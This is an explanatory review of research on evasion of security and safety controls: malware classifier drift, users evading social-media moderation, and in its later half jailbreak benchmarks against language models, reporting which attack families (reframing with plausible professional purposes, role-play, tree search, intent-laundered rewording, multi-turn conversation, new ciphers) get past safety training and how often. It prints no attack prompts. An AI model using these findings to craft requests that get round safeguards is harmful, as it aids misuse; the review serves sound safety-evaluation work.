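Broader crime figures don't show whether total losses from break-ins rose or fell. Losses that victims reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI* (2026). But $8.6 billion of this came from investment fraud, which usually doesn't require breaking into anything. Ransomware accounted for only $32.3 million (CyberScoop, 2026), or about 0.15% of the total. That is far less than the loss at Marks & Spencer alone, so the FBI's figure can't be close to the full cost of ransomware.

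### Why malware classifiers go out of date

Many security products use classifiers that learn from past examples which features distinguish malware from legitimate programs. The link between those features and malware changes after training, a problem called concept drift. Attackers rewrite their programs and new malware families appear, but legitimate developers also change how they write software. A classifier can therefore get worse even if no attacker is trying to evade it, so a falling detection rate does not prove displacement.

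Researchers can miss this decline if they split their data at random into training and test sets. The classifier then trains on some programs newer than those in the test set, which is impossible in real use. Suppose a classifier catches all malware from families it has seen and half of the malware from new families. With a random split, nearly every family appears in both sets, so the classifier catches almost 100%. If it trains on one year's malware and is tested on the next year's, 40% of which belongs to new families, it catches 80%.

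Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured this effect in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which roughly 10% were malware. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of honest apps wrongly flagged, and FN the number of malicious apps missed. A perfect classifier scores 1. The time-ordered test used apps from 2014 for training and apps from each month of the next two years for testing.

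| Classifier | F1 with a random split | Average F1 in time order |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

DREBIN, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, scored better than the other classifier in both tests. But the gap between them looked much smaller when the data was split at random than when it was split by time.

Pendlebury and colleagues also warned against tests with an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of honest apps. Its F1 is about 0.71 if 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.86 if half are. Researchers who fill half their test set with malware will therefore report a better score than users would get.

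Retraining slows the decline. Chen, Ding and Wagner, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), trained a classifier on one year of apps and saw its F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They retrained it regularly on a limited number of new apps, choosing those it was least sure about. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, theirs reduced the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. Human analysts must still label the chosen apps correctly, and the classifier remains out of date until they do.

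Even a well-maintained classifier can detect malware only in the programs it examines. Suppose it catches 95% of malware, and half of all intruders rely on malware at the point where it could stop them. It then stops about 48% of intrusions. If intruders switch to stolen passwords and remote-management software, and the share relying on malware falls to a fifth, the classifier stops only 19% of intrusions, even though it still catches 95% of malware in tests.

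## What happened when social platforms removed posts, words and users?

Social platforms can block a word, close a community or remove an account. People can respell a word in seconds, but rebuilding a community or an audience takes much longer, so displacement should be easiest when a platform blocks only words. Studies of moderation broadly fit this expectation. Many cover only one platform, though, so their data don't show whether a person who leaves has moved to another site or given up.

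### Blocked words and new spellings

Instagram blocked searches for some of the tags that people used to promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied what followed, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users adopted misspelled versions of the restricted tags, and the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher around the misspelled tags, and posts with those tags expressed more self-harm.

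The same pattern could appear if casual users left, so these figures don't show that the restrictions made anybody more ill. Suppose 80 casual users get 10 likes per post and 20 committed users get 13, for an average of 10.6. If the casual users leave and nobody else changes, the average rises to 13, an increase of 23%.

Attrition is probably only part of the explanation. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined over two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more common and moved further from the original words. Newcomers adopted the most altered spellings, so the new vocabulary spread partly through people who may never have used the original tags.

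*Stronger Together* (2025) uses the term algospeak for wording meant to evade automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven AI models on 700 examples of misinformation about Covid-19 at five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect but also harder to understand. A poster gains most from a disguise that gets past the filter but that readers can still follow. However, the experiment had no human readers, and regular members of a community may easily understand a code that a model cannot interpret.

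Users can also get past a text filter by using images and sounds instead of words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes people who promote eating disorders this way. The meanings of these images and sounds change quickly, so a filter trained on last year's images may miss this year's.

Many people who use coded words break no rule. Someone writing about a suicide attempt they survived may choose "unalive" because they fear a filter will hide the post. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2024 study of TikTok unrelated to the AI paper of the same name, counted how often altered tags appeared with ordinary ones. One misspelled recovery tag appeared 138 times, 69 of them alongside #recovery, and another appeared 61 times, 55 of them alongside #recovery. These counts suggest that people trying to recover also use altered tags, though someone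 promoting an eating disorder could add #recovery to disguise a post.

When honest users adopt a coded word, it becomes a weaker sign of rule-breaking. Suppose the word appears in 10% of rule-breaking posts and 0.01% of other posts, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If it spreads to 1% of other posts, the ratio drops to 10 to 1, and a platform that blocks the word will silence many people who did nothing wrong. This can cause serious harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) warns that very strict moderation of eating-disorder communities can remove support their members need.

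### Forums that Reddit closed

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums (subreddits) for harassment, including one that ridiculed fat people and one devoted to racist abuse of Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared members of these two forums with users of similar forums that stayed open. It matched each member to a user with a similar account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

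| | Fat-shaming forum | Its comparison group | Racist forum | Its comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Members who stayed on Reddit used far fewer hate words. Measured with a hand-checked word list, the gap in usage between members and comparison users shrank by 91% for the fat-shaming forum and 81% for the racist one. With a longer, automatically generated list, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Many members became more active in other subreddits, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hate words there among either the new arrivals or existing users.

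Part of the fall was automatic because the 2015 comparison included posts in the closed forums, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?*. Suppose a member writes 80 hate words a month in a forum and 20 elsewhere on Reddit. If Reddit closes the forum and the member then writes 16 elsewhere, the total falls by 84%, but the member's use of hate words elsewhere falls by only 20%. The 84% fall is still a real gain for Reddit, but most of it comes from the loss of the forum.

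In a later ban, in June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger closed forums with other Reddit users, excluding comments made in the closed forums. After the ban, the comments of people who had used the closed forums contained about 20% fewer slurs. The fall also appeared when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussions, so it did not come only from moving to politer forums.

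Members of the closed communities did not seem to regroup on Reddit. They replied to each other more often for about a week, then no more than before, though the most committed members commented 5% to 10% more in the remaining forums. A count of slurs misses hateful posts that contain none, so some of the 20% could reflect more careful wording.

An average can also hide people who got worse. *The Great Ban* (2024) examined 16 million comments by 17,000 users affected by the same ban. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. The study also found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit, whereas Di Lizia and Shevchenko saw no more departures than in their comparison group.

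### Communities that moved to their own websites

Reddit's data can't show what people did after they left. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum, about 7% of the members they studied, also appeared on Voat, a rival site. They suspected that the bans had not made the internet as a whole less hateful, but they did not measure this.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. One supported Donald Trump and moved in 2020, after Reddit stopped most members from posting. The other was for "incels", men who believe they will never have a partner, and moved in 2017 after Reddit banned it. The table covers the 120 days before and after each move.

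| | Trump forum, before | Trump forum, after | Incel forum, before | Incel forum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People posting | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Posts and comments per person | 37 | 69 | 20 | 181 |

The number of people posting fell by about half in the Trump community and by seven-eighths in the incel community. The volume of posts fell by only 10% in the Trump community and rose by 15% in the incel one. Yet Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that daily posts dropped by 55% and 73% respectively at the moment of the move, based on the gap between trend lines fitted to the periods before and after. The incel forum had been growing quickly and kept growing after the move, so its daily posts could drop sharply and still average more than before. The Trump forum also became busier after a police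 officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

There is therefore strong evidence that these communities lost people, but the evidence that they posted less depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the ban. The raw totals are also imperfect because the archive of Reddit posts has gaps.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether the people who moved became more active by matching usernames between Reddit and the new sites. The matched users had been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 posts in the Trump forum and 320 in the incel forum. After the move, the Trump forum users typically posted 43% less and the incel forum users 31% less. So posts per person seem to have risen through attrition, as casual members dropped out. But the matched users made up only about a fifth of the people on the new Trump site and an eighth of those on the incel site.

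The Trump community also became more hostile. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used software to rate posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats. The share rated severely toxic jumped by 42% when the community moved. It rose by 32% among users whose names matched across the two platforms, so the change did not come only from milder members leaving. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

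A smaller but more hostile community may do more or less harm, depending on the figures used. If the 42% rise applied to all posts, a 55% fall in posting would leave 36% fewer toxic posts, but a 10% fall would leave 28% more. The second result is probably too high, because the toxic share declined slowly after its initial jump. Fewer outsiders would also see these posts, since a separate website gets no visitors from Reddit's front page or search results.

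### Accounts removed after 6 January 2021

After Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues studied the effect in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. The panel included 1,361 of the removed accounts, which were responsible for 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

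McCabe and colleagues tested whether removing accounts changed what other people shared by comparing users who had followed removed accounts with users who had not. The followers also shared less misinformation after the removals, perhaps partly because they had less of it to repost. The users studied did not generally share more mainstream conservative news instead.

Many people Twitter had not removed also left. UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024) reports that the number of users in the panel who shared material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, had fallen from about 650 to about 200 two weeks after the removals.

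McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine how large the effect was, because the attack and the removals happened within days of each other. Followers of the removed accounts may have reacted to the attack or to Trump leaving office.

Vaccine misinformation, by contrast, apparently rose after the same January removals, according to *Explaining Twitter’s inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Vaccination campaigns were just beginning, so the increase may also have had another cause. The two studies are compatible, because removing people who spread false claims about an election need not affect those who spread them about vaccines.

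Facebook's removals of hate organisations are easier to assess because they did not all coincide with one major event. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed known members of such organisations. It compared changes in the behaviour of the organisations' audiences with changes among unaffected users. On average, the audiences viewed and produced less hateful content after the removals. The people closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first, but later also became less engaged. An evaluation that ended after a few weeks could therefore have made a short backlash look lasting.

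### Whether users moved to other platforms

The clearest case of displacement between platforms is Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. It went offline for about a month after the Capitol attack, when Amazon stopped hosting it. Researchers used Nielsen's records of what people did on their computers and phones, which cover many sites at once. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, reports that activity on Parler fell, but that a rise on other fringe sites almost exactly offset the fall. This corresponds to a weighted displacement quotient close to −1.

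Parler's users probably lost little, because they could find similar people and content on sites such as Gab and Rumble. Someone banned from Twitter loses a large general audience that no fringe site can replace. Moving to a fringe site therefore lowers v, the value in the attacker's payoff, much more for that person than for a Parler user.

In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) studied people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller rival, and compared those whom Twitter had banned with those active on both sites. The two groups posted similar content on Gettr, but the banned users were more likely to stay. Users active on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. Moving to a fringe site therefore does not always make people more hostile, although it seemed to do so in the Trump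 community.

In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), Horta Ribeiro said the Twitter study was methodologically strong but gave an incomplete picture, because misinformation may have increased elsewhere. To find out, researchers would need to measure how many people saw misinformation across all the main platforms, rather than just count posts, because a post on a fringe site usually reaches fewer people.

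### Content just inside the rules

Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules. When a platform removes every post that breaks a rule, borderline posts become the most extreme ones left, even if nobody changes what they write. Suppose 1,000 posts include 50 that break a rule and 50 that are borderline. If the platform removes the first 50, the borderline share rises from 5% to 5.3%. If users then rewrite 30 of the removed posts so that they are only borderline, the share rises to 8.2%.

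Platforms may also reward posts that nearly break their rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that people engage more with posts the closer they come to being prohibited, wherever the company sets the limit. He added that this happens even when people say afterwards that they didn't like what they saw. Facebook responded by showing borderline posts to fewer people, to remove the incentive to make them.

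Zuckerberg illustrated the claim with a curve that had no numbers, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The best independent support is indirect. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who found that toxic content increases engagement and that showing people less of it can make them use a platform less. However, toxicity is an imperfect guide to how close a post comes to breaking the rules, since even a polite post can break them.

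A change in the rules would better test why people engage with posts that come close to breaking them. If the closeness itself attracts people, a stricter rule should make milder posts more popular. If people are drawn to shocking material, the same posts should stay popular whatever the rules are. In both cases, a platform that ranks posts by engagement would promote harmful material.

However, removing hateful material does not necessarily reduce engagement. After the 2020 Reddit ban, the most committed members of the closed forums commented more elsewhere, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that their comments drew fewer replies.

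### How platforms estimate what they missed

A platform can estimate how often people see rule-breaking posts by having reviewers label a random sample of views. The share of views that showed a rule-breaking post, called the prevalence, includes posts the platform failed to find and so couldn't count directly. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put the prevalence of bullying on Facebook at 0.14% to 0.15% in the third quarter of 2021, or 14 to 15 views in every 10,000. Because the sample consists of views, a post that a million people see counts far more than one that ten people see.

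The sample has to be large because violations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 sampled views are of content that breaks a rule, the estimate is 0.10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also gives the number of items the company acted on and the proactive rate, the share of those items it found before a user reported them. Neither figure includes the posts the company missed. The table shows what can happen when half the people who break a rule switch to a code that neither the filter nor the reviewers recognise. It assumes the filter catches 90% of uncoded posts and each post left up gets 100 of the platform's 10 million views.

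| | Before the code | After the code |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts removed | 900 | 450 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 95% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 100 | 550 |
| Measured prevalence | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| True prevalence | 0.10% | 0.55% |

Measured prevalence halves while true prevalence rises more than fivefold. Random sampling includes coded posts, but that doesn't help if reviewers can't recognise them. Bullying can be hard to recognise even without coded language, because an insult that is harmless between friends may not be harmless from a stranger. Meta says this is why its bullying figures depend partly on user reports.

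Meta's latest figures, for the first half of 2026, show that prevalence can change for different reasons. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to using large language models to find posts it had been missing. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

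Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label posts differently. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to better training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 may partly reflect a new way of measuring it.

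In January 2025 Meta also relaxed several of its rules, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and reduced automated removals, saying it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had since fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today observed that a company that removes far less will also make fewer mistakes.

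The site also reported that proactive detection of bullying fell 20% over three quarters, and concluded that users were seeing more bullying. The proactive rate covers only the posts that Meta acted on, so it can't show whether users were seeing more, though they may have been.

Meta's error rate is low as a share of all posts but much higher as a share of the posts it acts on. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in one quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, so about one action in eleven was wrong. Both figures can be true because most posts break no rule and Meta never acts on them.

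When a platform relaxes a rule, the measured prevalence of violations can fall even if people see the same posts. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content only when a post also contained signs of a threat. Posts without such signs no longer count as violations under that rule. To separate this effect from a real improvement, Meta could have reviewers label the same sample of views under both the old rule and the new one.

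## Which jailbreaks still work on models trained to resist them?

In tests published in 2026, hiding a harmful request in a well-known cipher or encoding almost never worked on leading models. Rewriting the request so that it seemed to have a legitimate purpose still worked in up to 8% of attempts, and one newer model was more vulnerable to this than its predecessor.

### How a jailbreak benchmark works

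A jailbreak benchmark needs a list of harmful requests, a set of attack methods, a target model and a judge. Researchers apply each method to each request and send the result to the target. The judge then decides whether the reply is harmful. The judge is usually another AI model, because a large benchmark produces more replies than people can read.

Most attack methods belong to one of three families:

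- Disguised text hides the words of a request, for example in a cipher or by splitting it into fragments. Software can apply the same disguise to any request.
- Reframing gives the request a legitimate-looking purpose, such as research, staff training or fiction. The text stays readable and may resemble what honest users write.
- Adaptive search uses a second AI model as the attacker, which reads the target's reply, rewrites the request and tries again.

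The families overlap, because an adaptive search can produce any kind of prompt, including a reframing.

### Tests of three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared these jailbreak families on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety.

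Franco ran four kinds of attack. Static disguise applied six fixed changes, including encodings, ciphers and a well-known role-play template. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model reworded each request once, using techniques such as appeals to authority, and got no feedback. Iterative rewriting let the attacker respond to refusals for up to 12 rounds. Tree search developed several versions of a request at once for up to three rounds and dropped the weak ones.

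A fast scorer flagged possible successes, and five AI judges then assessed each one. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting (some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
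| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

"Attempt" means different things in different rows. A tree search on one request counts as one attempt, however many prompts it sends, while trying all six disguises on one request counts as six. Counting by request makes the comparison fairer. Static disguise succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1%, got through in any of the six disguises. Tree search got 667 through, more than eight times as many.

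Tree search may rely less on adapting to the model's replies than its name suggests. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply, so much of its success seems to come from sending several reworded versions of a request. The successes against Opus 4.8 that Franco describes individually all relied on reframing, and none on encoding.

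The models also failed on different subjects. Under persuasion and tree search combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded, Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%), and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%). Franco suggests that Fable 5.1 complies when a request has a plausible professional purpose, such as research on coercion. Many honest people ask about such subjects, so a filter that reads only the text could not easily separate these attacks from ordinary use.

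The rates depend on how strict the judges are. The strictest of the five confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%. In an earlier version of the study, Franco used three judges and a simple majority, and one judge confirmed nearly everything. Tree search scored 11.5% against Opus 4.8 in that version, instead of 8.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule Franco tried. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two judges were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more had to agree.

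Franco read a small sample of the successful persuasion attacks against Fable 5.1, but did not have people check the results at scale. About a fifth of the replies in that sample opened like a refusal or a warning but then gave the requested information, so a judge that read only the opening would have scored them as safe.

### Refusing more often or resisting better

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which cannot count as harmful. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that got a text reply, including written refusals.

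| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When empty replies are excluded, tree search works almost as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted tree search better mostly because it declined to engage. Persuasion attacks still work less well on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, and they succeed about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

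An attacker learns nothing from an empty reply, so the rate over all attempts better measures what attackers can get. The recalculated rate helps explain where the protection comes from. If a model is safer because it leaves many prompts unanswered, honest users probably lose answers too, and the developer may later relax the blocking for them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. That may be one reason Fable 5.1 replied more often, though Franco did not test this.

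The recalculated rates also have a weakness, because each covers only the prompts that one model replied to. If Fable 5 didn't reply to the most obviously harmful prompts, the ones it did reply to were milder or better worded than those Opus 4.8 replied to.

A larger problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco used the same attacker model on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but a newer one on Fable 5.1, so a better attacker could explain part of the rise. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success by a similar factor in every family of attacks, whereas the success rate of tree search on answered prompts rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%. This argument is not conclusive, because persuasion gets a single try and the attacker's writing may therefore matter more there than in a search that can discard its failures.

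Franco also points out that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and that a stronger attacker would not cause this drop. But Anthropic could have fixed the child-safety weakness while the stronger attacker raised the other rates. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so. For now, Fable 5.1 seems likely to be weaker than Fable 5 against persuasion, but how much weaker is uncertain.

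The fall in persuasion from 3.00% on Opus 4.8 to 0.42% on Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because the attacker was the same. Evidently, a developer can make reframing much less effective, at least for a time.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, covers a wider range of developers. It tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks applied. Each request was a single message. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks.

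The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe replies when the jailbreaks are added:

Resilience Gap = safe share for plain requests − safe share under attack

The gap here is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. It measures how much the attacks add, so it has to be read together with the starting level. A model that gave an unsafe reply to every request, with or without an attack, would have a gap of zero.

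The starting level explains some of the differences between subjects, because attacks can undo more refusals where models already refuse nearly every plain request. Unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content.

| Kind of attack | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 11.1% |
| Encoding, small changes to the text, or direct orders to ignore the rules | 12.0% to 14.9% |
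| Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format | 32.8% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |

On average, disguising requests or making small changes to their text raised the success rate by no more than about four percentage points over plain requests. Role-play roughly tripled the rate.

Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the larger ones. A negative gap can arise if a model recognises the style of a jailbreak and therefore refuses a request it would have answered in plain form. It can also arise if the model doesn't understand the altered request or the judge can't read the reply. Maple and colleagues could not tell which of these happened.

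### What the MLCommons judge could not score

When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. The second figure can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. A judge with that error rate would flag about 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, and more if some were unsafe, but the highest rate for any kind of attack was 35.7%.

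The 859 human-labelled replies all came from jailbreak attempts and were presumably harder to judge than typical ones, and one person labelled most of them. Nobody can therefore use these error rates to correct the published results. Large differences, such as the one between role-play and encoding, are more believable than small ones, but even these could be partly wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on fiction than on other text.

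The benchmark also has no result for a category called content framing and deception. Maple and colleagues ran an attack of this kind but left it out because their judge could not assess it properly. Judging by its name, this category is the closest to Franco's persuasion attacks, which worked best against Fable 5.1 for the effort involved. Including it might raise or lower the overall figure of 18.65%.

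### Why role-play failed in one study and worked in the other

Franco's static disguises, which included a role-play template, succeeded as a group in less than 0.2% of attempts. But in the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and templates were the most effective category.

The two studies probably used "role-play" to mean different things. Franco's template is a fixed script of a kind that has circulated for years, so a developer can train a model to refuse it. Role-play can also mean a new scene written for each request, which Franco classes as persuasion. Maple and colleagues did not publish their prompts, but they tried several settings for each attack and kept those that worked best on three trial models.

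The targets were also easier. The models MLCommons tested included some small ones, and it used only requests that at least two of 12 models had already answered unsafely without a jailbreak.

The definition of success may also matter. Maple and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if it gives usable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. A villain in a story can easily treat the act as acceptable without giving usable help. Franco's judges had to find the reply itself harmful, so some of the 35.7% might not have counted in Franco's study.

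How researchers count attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of a fictional-scenario attack and a rewriting attack. Researchers would have to run the same role-play prompts on both sets of models, with the same judge, to learn how much each difference matters.

### Test requests that announce bad intent

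Many benchmarks take their harmful requests from a few public datasets, and real attackers may word their requests differently. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the requests in two popular datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of words that make a criminal purpose obvious. The requests are also repetitive. Merging near-duplicates in AdvBench reduced its 520 requests to 207.

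They then had an AI model rewrite the requests to remove the giveaway wording but keep the aim and details, and sent both versions to ten models. For the third dataset, StrongREJECT, they replaced one of the ten models.

| Dataset | Success rate, original wording | Success rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

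Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models refused requests more for their wording than for their intent. The evidence is strong but imperfect, because the rewriting replaced loaded words and could also move a request into an invented setting such as a game. That is a form of reframing, so the rise combines the effect of milder words with that of a jailbreak. The same AI model also did both the rewriting and the judging.

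These rates are about ten times as high as any in Franco's main results. Franco tested newer models and used a stricter panel, and the rewriting methods differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better training.

The wording of datasets also affects comparisons between families of attack. Reframing a request usually removes the words that reveal bad intent, while a disguise such as a cipher only hides them until the model decodes the message. Disguises are therefore at a disadvantage on datasets whose requests openly state bad intent, which they would not be with carefully worded requests. This may explain some of reframing's lead over disguise, although no study here has tested disguises on both versions of a request.

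### Longer conversations

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues showed in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* how much testing with a narrow set of attacks can miss. They tested four defences on the same small open model, Llama 3 8B. Experienced testers each had up to half an hour to obtain a harmful reply through conversation, and up to three testers could try each of 240 requests.

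Human attackers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, depending on the defence. Against one defence they succeeded on 75.4%, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 10.0%. The human attackers could also send several messages, while the automated attacks could send only one. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates.

In more recent results, long conversations helped attackers against some models but not all. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations. The attack success rate was higher in conversations for GPT-5.4 (24.68%, against 2.74% for single messages) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, against 18.10%), but about 35 percentage points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. MLCommons tested only single messages, so its ranking of models may not hold for conversations.

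### Whether weak models can read the disguise

A low success rate for disguised text may mean that the model couldn't decode the request and gave a harmless reply, rather than that its safety training worked. Maple and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for their low success rates with encoded requests. Once a model is capable enough to understand the hidden request, the attack works unless its training also covers that disguise.

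There is good evidence that such a threshold exists. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three Claude models answering science questions in cipher. Accuracy correlated closely with success at decoding (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that the weaker Haiku 4.5 could not. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reported a similar pattern. Asking for replies in cipher seemed to make no difference overall, but success nearly doubled when the researchers counted only the cases where the model had understood.

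Misunderstanding is therefore a plausible explanation for the smaller MLCommons models' results, but a poor one for Franco's, because Opus 4.8 and the Fable models are newer than Opus 4.5 and the disguises included simple, well-known encodings. Those models probably understood the requests and refused them.

A direct test would disguise harmless questions in the same way. If a model answers those correctly but refuses the harmful ones, it can read the disguise and is refusing the harmful content. If it fails at both, its low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety and could rise in a more capable version.

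Some disguises have begun to work as models improved. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one that produced only gibberish on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but works on Gemini 3 and recent GPT-5 models. Franco's conclusion that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on leading models is therefore too broad, because Franco's study tested six documented disguises and more capable models can follow new ones. Majumdar and Chavan analysed this kind of growing attack surface, where developers eventually fix each weakness but new ones keep appearing.

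### How the weak points change between models

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, comes closest to measuring change over time. Mitra ran the same automated search against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The search tried combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm, kept the best attack for each, and varied those attacks to find better ones.

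| Success rate of attacks developed for each model | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

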